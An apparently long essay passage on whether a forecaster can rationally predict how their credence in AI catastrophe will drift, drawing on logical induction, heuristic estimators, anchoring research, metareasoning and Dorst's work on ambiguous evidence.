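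The theorem doesn't guarantee that the average stays near zero, and no good reasoner could guarantee that for every list. Suppose a list comes in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sentences. Each cluster has its own remote digit of π, and its sentences are all true or all false depending on whether that digit is even. While the reasoner can't compute the digit, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence. If the cluster of 1,000 is true and the cluster of 10,000 is false, at least 90% of the sentences are true after 1,111, but at most 10% are true after 11,111. The reasoner's prices then look far too low at the first point and far too high at the second, even though each was right given what the reasoner could compute.

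### What a logical inductor expects of itself

The theorems so far describe how the prices actually move. To anticipate an update, the reasoner must have expectations about how they will move, which requires credences about its own future credences.

A logical inductor can have expectations about its own later prices because a program computes them. Its price for S on day 1,000 is the output of a known calculation that it hasn't had time to run, like a remote digit of π. The sentence "on day 1,000 the price of S will be above 60 cents" therefore has its own share and price. To form an expectation on day n, the inductor averages its prices for the claims that the later price will be above 0, above 1/n, above 2/n and so on. Eₙ denotes this expectation.

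Now choose a rule that assigns a later day m to each day n, such as m = 2n or m = 2ⁿ. The theorem called *No Expected Net Update* is:

Pₙ(Sₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(Sₙ)]

The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The relation is the martingale property for a reasoner that learns by thinking as well as by reading published proofs.

A trade shows why the theorem should hold. Suppose the inductor prices S at 30 cents but expects the price on day m to be 60. A trader buys a share of S for 30 cents. It also sells the inductor a bundle of claims that pays whatever S costs on day m, and the inductor pays 60 cents for it. On day m the trader sells its share of S to cover what it owes on the bundle. It keeps 30 cents whether the price has risen or fallen, so the inductor loses money by expecting drift even if the drift never happens.

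*Self-Trust* concerns particular later credences instead of their average. Let pₙ be some probability, such as 95%. Let hₙ be 1 if the price of Sₙ on day m is clearly above pₙ and 0 if it isn't, with a gradual change over a narrow band just above pₙ. Let tₙ be 1 if Sₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

Eₙ[tₙ × hₙ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[hₙ]

The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. As long as Eₙ[hₙ] does not also shrink to zero, we can divide both sides by it. The result is that a logical inductor's probability for a sentence, *given* that it will later assign that sentence more than 95%, is about 95% or higher. This holds even if its current probability for the sentence is low. Philosophers call a similar rule for people the reflection principle.

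The narrow band is there because some sentences are about the inductor's own prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price on day m is below 50 cents. If the price that day is 50 cents or more, the sentence is certainly false, so a reasoner that trusted its later credence would be wrong. A gradual threshold lets the inductor disagree with its later self about such sentences and still trust it in ordinary cases.

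Unlike the proof for evidence, No Expected Net Update covers changes that come from thinking. But it applies to logical inductors, and only in the long run.

### What the criterion leaves open

Under all these theorems, the prices eventually stay within any given margin of error, but Garrabrant and colleagues put no limit on how many days that may take.

No algorithm could calculate such a limit in general. If one could, it would give, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. You could then find out whether any sentence S is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If S is provable, you will find a proof. If it isn't, another of the theorems guarantees that its price settles strictly below $1, so for some margin you will see the price outside that margin after the given day. This method would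 determine whether any sentence is provable, which logicians have shown no program can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists, among the gaps in the theory, the lack of usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs.

The criterion also places no restriction on any finite stretch of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two reasoners' prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. You could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor. A logical inductor could also open ten questions at 30 cents and let each one climb predictably to 60. A trader who noticed would make $3, or $3,000 if there were ten thousand such questions, and the criterion allows both because the profit is finite. It does rule out an endless series of such questions,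 even if they appear only once every hundred years, because the trader's profit would then grow without limit.

The rule also applies only to trends that a fast program can detect. If there is no fast way to predict remote digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7, and keeps it there until it can work out the answer. The probabilities of the true claims all rise from about 10% to 100%, but the rule allows this trend because no fast program can pick out the true claims in advance.

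Something similar could happen with arguments about AI risk. Suppose ten years of careful work would show that a certain kind of argument nearly always fails. Someone who had done that work could predict that newcomers' credences would fall too. By the standard of logical induction, this wouldn't show that the newcomers were irrational, because they had no quick way to learn that such arguments usually fail.

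No Expected Net Update could apply to claims about AI catastrophe, even though they aren't claims of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic sentences could be about the pixels of a webcam image, and that one inductor could learn about mathematics and the physical world together, though they leave the details to later work. The result is about lists of sentences, but a list can repeat the same sentence every day, so it can also cover the single question behind a p(doom), once enough days have passed.

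The logical induction criterion applies to an infinite table of probabilities, and it permits any numbers in the few entries that a person's p(doom) fills this year. Someone who is at 5% today and expects to be at 15% next month is not violating it. For the same reason, meeting the criterion wouldn't show that 5% is a sensible number.

Unlike the algorithm, a human forecaster also chooses what to think about, and can be misled by their own choice of what to look for. Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm has "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations" towards a particular question.

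### Learning one's own pattern of drift

One could still argue that the ban applies to real forecasters, because they answer many questions. Suppose the person at 5% has recorded a hundred earlier forecasts, each before and after a month of thought, and the later numbers were 10 points higher on average. Since the forecaster can recognise both the kind of question and the trend, they can act as the trader and start the next forecast higher.

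A stronger version of Recurring Unbiasedness, called *Unbiasedness From Feedback*, supports this reply. It applies when a fast program can work out the answer to each selected question before the next one comes up. The average error then converges to zero. Forecasters won't soon get such feedback on whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2060, but they can check a claim like "after a month of thought, my credence will be above 10%" once the month is over. They can therefore learn how their own credences drift long before they learn whether their forecasts were right.

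A modest number of questions can be enough to detect a drift. If the changes vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of ten changes is uncertain by about 6 points, so a drift of 10 points could easily be luck. With a hundred questions, the uncertainty falls to 2 points, and the same drift would be hard to dismiss as luck.

That calculation assumes the changes are unrelated, which is a serious problem for AI forecasts. Suppose a person becomes convinced that AI systems will seek power and raises their credence on a hundred questions about AI. Those hundred changes give them only one event to learn from, as with a cluster of sentences that all depend on one digit of π. The next argument they think through may move all hundred credences the other way.

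It may also be unclear which earlier questions are relevant. A person's forecasts about technology might usually rise with thought while their forecasts about disasters usually fall, and a p(doom) belongs to both groups. A logical inductor eventually becomes unbiased on every suitable group that a fast program can pick out, but the theorems don't specify which group to rely on when the record is short. The reply therefore works best as practical advice for people with long records on unrelated questions. If they find a steady drift and ignore it, they are repeating a mistake they could correct, even though no theorem rules out any one of their forecasts.

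### Decisions and finite sets of claims

Logical inductors only set prices, but Oesterheld and colleagues developed a related standard for agents that have to act. These agents face a series of decision problems, which may include bets on digits of π or games against other agents. Different hypotheses predict different rewards for the agent. A rational agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true.

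Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents learn to value a lottery at its expected reward, even if the lottery only looks random to them. An agent should therefore learn to value a ticket at 10 cents if it pays $1 when some remote digit of π is a 7. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove which strategies such agents can settle into when they play against each other.

This standard gives an agent a reason to care about foreseeable drift in its valuations. Suppose an agent keeps selling tickets for 30 cents when it could have sold them a month later for 60. The hypothesis "wait, and you will get 60 cents" would prove correct every time the agent tested it, and the agent would have to start following it. But the standard again sets no deadline, since it requires only that the agent test hypotheses infinitely often, so selling ten tickets too cheaply does not violate it.

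*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the field's open problems, still presents the 2016 criterion as one answer to logical uncertainty. It applies the criterion to programs that decide whether to cooperate by trying to prove things about each other. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. With limited time, FairBot either finds a proof or gives up, and it can't record that cooperation looks likely. A logical inductor could give a probability during the search. This is a new use for the criterion, but it doesn't supply the missing deadline.

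*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) defines how exploitable a language model is on a finite set of claims whose logical relations are known, so the measure doesn't depend on the model's long-run behavior. A trader may buy and sell shares in these claims at the model's credences, up to a total of one share. The model's exploitability is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, whichever claims turn out to be true. Other versions of the definition allow only limited classes of traders.

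For example, if a model gives a claim 30% and its negation 50%, a trader can buy half a share of each. That costs 15 + 25 = 40 cents and always pays 50, for a profit of 10 cents. The definition also requires what economists call the law of one price, which means that a model should give a claim the same credence in any wording or language. If the model gives a claim 30% in English and 60% in French, a trader can buy half a share at the English price and sell half at the French price, for a guaranteed profit of 15 cents.

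This kind of test can find a fault in a single afternoon's answers, which the logical induction criterion never can. But the test only compares credences that the model would give at one time. A person who gives AI catastrophe 5% today and expects to give it 15% after a month of thought could pass with an exploitability of zero, because the 5% can fit with all their other credences today, including those about what they will think next month. To profit from the gap, a trader would have to trade again in a month at the new price, and by then the person might have moved to 2%.

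## How should an estimate respond to arguments that prove nothing?

Checking a person's credences for guaranteed losses can show that they are inconsistent, but not how far the person should move them after hearing an argument. Garber's scientist, Demski's mathematician and a logical inductor all learn from proved theorems. But most arguments about hard questions make an answer more or less likely without proving it, and a later argument may overturn them.

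In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the mathematics of AI safety, asked whether arguments that prove nothing could have rules as exact as the rules for proofs. They describe a *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical program that uses supplied arguments about a mathematical expression to give a best guess at its value. The estimator always gives a number, even before it has any arguments, whereas a program that checks proofs gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof.

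### Presuming independence

Their main example is about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we want to estimate how many pairs there are below a million. By a standard approximation, about one in 13.8 of those numbers is prime. If we know nothing about how "x is prime" relates to "x + 2 is prime", we can treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities. That gives one pair for every 191 numbers, or about 5,200 pairs. Treating the two as independent by default is called the *presumption of independence*.

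Further arguments then revise the estimate. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This and similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on raise the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. Allowing for primes being more common among smaller numbers brings it to about 8,250, compared with the true count of 8,169.

Applied to neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1, the same method predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs are both prime. That estimate falls to zero once someone notices that one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues accept that their probabilities cover only chance, such as an unusual run of primes, and leave out the possibility that somebody will find an overlooked connection. So a forecaster who wants to satisfy the martingale property can't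 simply adopt a heuristic estimate as a credence. If an estimate of 100% has a 5% chance of falling to zero because its argument fails, the average later estimate is 95%.

A logical inductor wouldn't change its probability for a conjecture just because someone stated a good argument that doesn't prove it. It would give such arguments weight only after they had predicted well.

Christiano and colleagues list several requirements for a good estimator. Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and it should respect proofs, so that a proof that a quantity is at least zero rules out a negative estimate. Repeating arguments, reordering them or adding an irrelevant one should not change the estimate. These requirements exclude some natural rules, such as always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that nobody has ruled out. Suppose A and B are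 each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove more than that. The midpoint rule gives an estimate of 1/2 to each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products must equal 1 and the others 0, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. Presuming that A and B are independent gives each product an estimate of 1/4, and these estimates add up to 1.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all the requirements. An algorithm in Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) handles sums and proofs correctly for logic circuits, but an uninformative argument can change its estimates.

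They deliberately didn't require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid argument has moved the estimate further from the truth.

### Unpredictable errors

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They modelled this principle on the martingale property.

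The running example is Y, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before calculating anything, the sensible guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which moves the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The next three digits are 4, 1 and 9, which move it to 90, 86.5 and 91. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

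The estimate ended 12 points lower, but nobody could have foreseen that without calculating digits. Before the estimator calculates the first digit, the next estimate is equally likely to be any of ten values from 85.5 to 94.5, and their average is 90. A change of 12 points isn't surprising, since the standard deviation of a sum of twenty random digits is about 13.

To state the principle in general, write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. *Iterated estimation* requires that:

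G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The estimator's output is a number, so it can itself be estimated. The left side is the estimator's prediction, using only the arguments in Π′, of what its estimate would be given all of Π. That prediction must equal its current estimate. For instance, after the first digit the estimate is 90.5, so the predicted estimate after the second digit must also be 90.5, even though the second digit will bring it to 90.

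No Expected Net Update has the same form as iterated estimation but holds only in the long run, whereas iterated estimation would hold exactly from the first argument onwards.

Christiano and colleagues also propose a more demanding property, *error orthogonality*. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ taken from Π:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is the error that remains in the estimate of Y after accounting for all the arguments in Π. The second is an estimate of another quantity, X, based on some of the same arguments. If the estimator's expected value for the product is not zero, adding some multiple of the estimate of X could improve the estimate of Y.

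An estimator that overreacts shows why the second property is useful. Suppose it starts at 90, adds two points for every point the first digit is above 4.5, and subtracts two for every point below. A 9 would take it to 99, when the right estimate is 94.5, and a 0 would take it to 81, when the right estimate is 85.5. Its ten possible estimates still average 90, so the expected change before the calculation is zero, as iterated estimation requires. But its estimate will be too high whenever the digit is high and too low whenever the digit is low. If X is the first digit, the left side of the equation is −8.25. A forecaster who changes an estimate too much in response to each new argument makes the same error, even if the changes average to zero.

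Neither property stops an advocate from moving the estimate by choosing what to mention. Showing the estimator only the digits of √101 and √104, a 5 and a 9, moves its estimate to 95. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an estimator should detect such selection or whether someone else should judge the quality of the arguments before the estimator receives them.

### Satisfying the rule by fiat

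An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation without reasoning well, by recognising when it is being asked to predict its own later estimate and repeating its current one. Christiano and colleagues call this satisfying the property "by fiat". They want the property to follow from how an estimator handles arguments in general. They don't know whether the requirements about sums and proofs would exclude this trick.

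A person can do the same thing. Suppose someone who thinks AI catastrophe has a 5% chance is asked what probability they expect to give after a month of thought. They can answer "5%" because they know the rule, without considering how their mind is likely to change.

The two properties are also hard to use in designing an estimator. Even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own output, so nobody can work out what the equation requires without knowing the estimator's code.

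### The cost of merging two arguments

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't ask the estimator about itself. Choose a probability distribution over similar problems, and check the errors across them. An estimate f(Y) is *accurate* with respect to a quantity X if:

average of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0

With X = 1, this means the estimates are right on average. For other choices of X, it means that adding a multiple of X wouldn't improve them. Linear regression finds the best weights for combining several estimates, so it can merge arguments in a way that meets this standard, but the weights are difficult to calculate.

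One test case was the average product of several normally distributed quantities with mean zero. For four quantities, the answer depends on their covariances, which measure how they vary together:

c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃

There is one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs, so twenty quantities give 654,729,075 terms. An argument here is a shortcut for adding up some of these terms. When the covariances are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, each such partial sum is accurate by itself.

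Merging two partial sums requires knowing how many terms they share. Suppose each covers ten terms. The best estimate is their total if they share none, two-thirds of their total if they share five, and half if they share all ten. With longer lists, counting the shared terms can be extremely difficult. Christiano and colleagues show how to translate any logical formula of a standard type into two such lists, so that each shared term corresponds to one way of making the formula true. Counting the shared terms would therefore count all the ways of making the formula true. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard *#P-hard*, and no known algorithm solves them quickly in general.

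The theorem covers only exact weights for estimates that are weighted sums of the two arguments. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no fast method of any kind merges such arguments accurately. An approximate merge is easier, because one can draw terms at random from one list and check how many are also on the other. Their sampling method can still be very slow when the lists are nearly identical, such as two enormous lists that differ by a single term.

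The other test case was the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. It is also #P-hard to compute. Presuming independence in different ways gives three quick estimates, using the row totals, the column totals or the total of the whole grid. Linear regression can merge the three accurately over random grids. But for a three-by-three grid containing a single 1 and eight zeros, the merged estimate is negative, which is impossible for the permanent of a grid without negative entries. Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the whole-grid estimate avoids this mistake and has a sensible justification, but it fails the accuracy test.

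Accuracy also depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution. That choice would be even harder for AI catastrophe, since there is no agreed list of similar questions. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy could not adequately replace their two original properties. They still thought a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable in some sense, but had no formal version of this that satisfied them.

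These results suggest that avoiding predictable errors could take too much work for a practical reasoner, though they don't prove that such a reasoner must make them. Two essays on AI risk may share some assumptions, and a reader who treats the essays as independent will count those assumptions twice, an error that a better reasoner could foresee. If finding exact weights for two simple sums can be this hard, a reader with dozens of overlapping essays will probably have to accept some of these errors.

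### Estimating without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a more concrete goal. The usual way to estimate a neural network's average output is to run the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an estimator given a short explanation of the network's structure should be able to do at least as well in the same computing time, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Researchers can check this standard directly because it concerns the size of errors rather than their predictability.

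They have met it for some random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with simple approximations to the values in each layer and add corrections for how those values vary together. They prove that for sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers, and under some technical conditions, this method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy.

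In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Wu and other researchers present methods that roughly match sampling on several random problems but are "further behind" on permanents of grids of random zeros and ones. Trained networks are also unsolved, because current methods don't track the structure that training creates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it in an estimate.

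The ban on extrapolating from tested inputs can make an estimator's updates predictable to others. *Competing with sampling* considers a network with 2ⁿ possible inputs and an initial argument that its average output is 0. The estimator then tries a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but ARC's estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument connecting those inputs to the rest. If the output is always 1, every further test will raise the estimate slightly. Anyone who extrapolates from the first hundred tests can foresee this, but the estimator expects no change until someone gives it an argument that explains the pattern.

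## Can a reasoner short of time foresee where more thinking will lead?

ARC's estimator doesn't predict its own drift because its rules forbid extrapolating from past results, but people are free to extrapolate. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI catastrophe by 2060 at 5%, and thinks a month of reflection would leave them at either 5% or 25%, with equal chances. Their expected later credence is 15%. They don't have a month to spare, but they worked out that average in a few seconds, so they seem to have reason to move to 15% today.

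The benefit of moving can be calculated. Score a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that lower scores are better. Suppose the later credences would be calibrated, meaning that the catastrophe has a 25% chance if the forecaster ends up at 25%, and a 5% chance if they end up at 5%. Its overall chance is then 15%, and the expected score for staying at 5% is:

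0.15 × 0.95² + 0.85 × 0.05² = 0.1375

Moving to 15% improves the expected score to 0.1275, and the month of thinking would improve it to 0.1175. So the forecaster can get half the benefit of the month without doing the thinking.

If a reasoner can compute, with little effort, the average of the credences that more thinking might lead it to, it can adopt that average as its credence now. If it still expects its credence to rise or fall on average, it has made a mistake. This argument requires that the later credences deserve trust and that forecasting them takes less effort than the thinking itself, but it doesn't require logical omniscience.

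A reasoner can easily forecast its average later credence that a remote digit of π is a 7, which is plainly 10%. But the only way to find out how convincing an argument nobody has examined yet will seem may be to examine it. Logical induction allows for this by forbidding only the drift that a polynomial-time trader could exploit. A forecaster's own half-finished thinking is often harder to predict than the digit but easier than the unexamined argument.

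### Stopping early

Psychologists have studied a kind of thinking that regularly stops too early. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates than people who had seen a low one. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have just considered, the *anchor*, and don't adjust it far enough.

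Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that stopping short can be a sensible use of limited time. In their model, a person has a current estimate and considers a small random change to it. If the new value is more probable, given what the person knows, they accept the change. If it is only half as probable as the old one, they accept it half the time. After enough repetitions, each value comes up as often as the person's knowledge warrants, wherever the process began. Statisticians use this procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from complicated distributions. If the person stops early, though, their estimate will still tend to be close to the anchor. On average:

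estimate after t steps ≈ rᵗ × anchor + (1 − rᵗ) × target

Here r is the share of the gap that remains after each step. The target is the value the person's own knowledge supports, which may not be the truth.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 5%, their knowledge supports 20%, and each hour of thought closes half the remaining gap. They will be at 12.5% after one hour, 16.25% after two and about 18% after three. If an hour is worth two points of error to them, the first two hours are worthwhile because they remove 7.5 and 3.75 points. The third would remove less than two, so they should stop at 16.25%, even though that is still too low. Lieder and colleagues likewise find that, for a wide range of realistic trade-offs between time and error, the best number of adjustments is much too small to remove the bias. In an earlier paper, *Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring*, Lieder and others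 found that such a process allows reasonably accurate decisions long before the influence of the starting point has worn off.

But a forecaster who knows that each hour closes half the remaining gap, and who can extrapolate, would be making a mistake by stopping at 12.5%. They moved 7.5 points in the first hour, so they must have another 7.5 to go, and they can move to 20% at once. The person in the model can't do this because the model allows only two mental operations, proposing a change and accepting or rejecting it, though they make the best use of those two.

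The target depends on how quickly thinking closes the gap. If the first hour closed three-quarters of it, the target is 15%, but if it closed a tenth, the target is 80%. A forecaster who doesn't know the rate can't tell how much further to go, although an observer who has watched many people think about similar questions might be able to predict the rest of the drift. If the path were smooth, the forecaster could work out the rate after a second hour, because the second step would be half the size of the first. However, the formula describes an average over many attempts. A single attempt moves back and forth, so nobody can reliably infer the rate from their own last few changes of mind.

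The direction of a change may be easier to foresee than its size. A forecaster who has no idea whether 5% is too high or too low expects no change at first. If an hour of thought then raises their estimate to 12.5%, the model implies that the target is probably higher still.

Lieder and colleagues cite experiments by Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson in which people who were motivated to be accurate adjusted their estimates further only if they knew which way to go. For example, Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F and know that they have to go down, whereas a starting number from a wheel of fortune gives no clue about which way to adjust.

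A forecaster may also anchor on their own last answer. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a newer sampling model in which a learner starts from their previous belief and repeats their previous prediction if new samples don't improve accuracy enough. A forecaster who gives the same p(doom) two years running may have thought it through again and found no reason to change it, or may have stopped thinking early.

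### What a computation is worth

Thinking can be worthwhile even if the reasoner expects no change on average. In the theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about what to think about, a computation is like an experiment whose result the reasoner hasn't seen yet. Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed this idea in 1968, Good as a way to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later turned it into a formal theory and applied it to the board game Othello.

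Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, develop the theory for programs that choose between actions by simulating what might happen. Each computation has a cost c. After N computations, the program stops and takes whichever action then looks best. The value of a plan for thinking is:

average of (expected value of the best-looking action at the end − c × N)

One of their examples can be described as a game in which a program chooses between two moves. Move A wins half the time. Move B wins either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the program considers these equally likely, so it expects B to win half the time too. Before choosing, it can simulate a game in which it plays B. A simulated win raises its estimate of B's chance to 5/9, and a loss lowers it to 4/9. These results are equally likely, so the expected change in the estimate is zero. But the program will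 play B after a win and A after a loss, so its overall chance of winning the real game rises from 50% to about 52.8%. The simulation is worth running if doing so lowers the program's chance of winning by less than about 2.8 percentage points.

Suppose the simulation ends in a loss. One more simulation can't help, because even a win would only bring B back level with A. But two wins in a row would put B ahead, so it is worth running more simulations if they take little enough time. Hay and colleagues show that a program that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early for this reason. Similarly, a person could be right every evening that another hour of thinking about AI risk wouldn't change their plans, even if a month of it would.

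They also prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c, the penalty for each computation. Knowing which moves would win would raise the program's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, so with a penalty of one percentage point per simulation, it should run at most 25 simulations on average.

The value of thinking therefore depends on whether it could change a decision, not on the size of the expected change in probability. Suppose someone's p(doom) is 5%, and they would change careers if it rose above 10%. If a month of thought had a one-in-six chance of raising it to 20% and would otherwise lower it to 2%, the expected change would be zero, but they might change careers as a result. If the month were certain to raise it to 8%, the expected change would be three percentage points, but they would have no reason, as far as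 this decision goes, to spend the month thinking.

Programs of this kind satisfy the martingale property automatically, because they have a probability model of what each computation will show and always report the model's average. Such a model is easy to write for simulated games. People rarely have one for their own next month of thinking, and building one would also take thinking.

### Searching for words

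The argument from easy foresight also depended on the later credences being calibrated. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that a rational person's later credences may not be calibrated, and that the average of those credences can then drift in a way the person foresees and shouldn't correct. Dorst says this happens when evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that it is rational to be unsure what it supports.

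Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, gives an example with three engineers who share their evidence about whether a plane is safe. One is at 50%, one is at 90%, and the third, Mil, is at 70% because she isn't sure which of them has read the evidence correctly. She had been leaning towards the lower figure, and went up to 70% only out of respect for the colleague at 90%, who is more expert. If she learns that her own 70% was the rational response, she should drop to 60%, because she then knows that this colleague was wrong.

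The main example in *Rational Polarization* is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you see a string with blanks that you can fill in to make an English word, such as P_A_ET (planet). If it lands tails, you see a string that no English word fits, such as P_G_ER. After seven seconds, you state your credence that there is a word. Suppose you find the word half the time when there is one.

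| What happens | Chance | Standard Bayesian credence | Credence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but you don't find it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| You find the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

A standard Bayesian who finds no word learns only that the search failed, and drops to 1/3 either way. Dorst thinks that a string with a completion can also *look* like a word, and that you can rationally respond to this without being sure that you have seen it. If you don't find a word, you can't tell whether the rational credence is 1/3 or 2/3. (If you could, you would know the answer.)

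In this model you can easily work out, before seeing the letters, that your average later credence will be 58%. Your credence rises by 33 points on average when there is a word and falls by only 17 when there isn't, because words are easier to recognise than their absence. Moving to 58% in advance would still be a mistake, because the coin is fair. Your expected squared error is 0.25 if you stay at 50% and about 0.257 if you move to 58%. Looking at the letters is worthwhile because it lowers the error to 0.083, compared with 0.167 for the standard Bayesian.

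Dorst defends such updates as useful. An update has *value* if, whatever decision you faced, you would be at least as happy to make it using your later credences as using your current ones. Dorst proves that if rational people always know which credences are rational, the updates with value are exactly those that satisfy the martingale property. But if rational people can be unsure which credences are rational, an update can have value and still violate the property.

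Standard Bayesians object that if the letters give you a hint, the hint is part of what you learned, and you should condition on it. They may also find the comparison of errors unfair, since Dorst's reasoner responds to a difference that the standard one has to ignore. Dorst replies that these critics assume that anyone who can respond to a difference can also be certain which side of it they are on. The reply is fair, but it makes the example depend on whether people respond to hints they can't identify.

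Dorst ran an experiment with 250 people recruited online, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each person did four tasks, with a new coin toss for each. Half did word puzzles. For some of them, heads meant that there was a word to find, and for the others tails did. The rest saw a marble drawn from an urn. Depending on the coin, the urn held either one black marble and one of another colour, or two that weren't black. A black marble reveals how the coin landed, just as finding a word does. Any other marble is weak but unambiguous evidence, because you can work out exactly how weak it is.

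In the word puzzles, the average credence in heads was 57.7% for people whose words came with heads and 36.3% for people whose words came with tails, a gap of 21 points. With the urns, the averages were 54.6% and 48.1%, a gap of 6.5 points. The gap was larger for the word puzzles than for the urns, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 23 points.

The evidence for Dorst's explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. One of the six predictions failed, since 57.7% was not significantly higher than 54.6%. Dorst also added the interval for the difference between gaps after registering the plan for the study. The most direct test used people who said they hadn't found a word. On average, they were 42% confident that there was a word when there was one and 39% confident when there wasn't, which is not a significant difference. The model in the table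 predicts 67% and 33%. The difference was significant, at 52% to 45%, only when Dorst counted people as having found a word if they reported 100% confidence, which was not part of the plan.

People also stayed close to 50% on average when the string had no completion. They may have failed to treat an unsuccessful search as evidence. In that case the drift was an ordinary error, and they could have reduced it by lowering their credence whenever they found nothing. As Dorst acknowledges, the experiment shows that the experimenter could predict the shift, but not that the participants could.

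Even if Dorst is right about single searches, ambiguity allows only limited drift. If an update has value and you are at least 90% sure that you will end up at 90% or higher, your credence must already be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Ville's bound sets the same limit for an ordinary Bayesian. So with or without ambiguity, someone at 5% on AI catastrophe can give at most a one-in-three chance that a month of thought will leave them at 15% or more.

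To allow larger drifts, Dorst weakens the requirement so that an update needs to have value only for the questions the person should care about. In the example, someone does many word puzzles in a row and forgets the letters after each one. They expect each puzzle to make them more accurate about the coins, yet they can predict that they will end up almost certain that more than half landed heads. At the start they wouldn't choose to do the whole series, but at each point they want to do the next puzzle. This idea of rationality is much more controversial, because it accepts a series of steps that the person expects to end badly.

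Dorst thinks that looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a word. If you find one, you know what to conclude, but if you don't, you may wonder whether you missed it. Someone who spends a month looking for flaws in an argument for AI catastrophe might therefore expect to become less worried on average, while someone who looks for flaws in a reassuring argument might expect to become more worried.

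### A few considerations at a time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about AI risk, describes a different kind of instability. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems suspiciously specific. The researcher Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so the probability they give depends on which part they happen to be thinking about.

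A perfect Bayesian couldn't expect its credence to keep swinging up and down. By Ville's bound, a credence of 20% has less than a 0.5% chance of rising to 30% and falling back to 20% ten times.

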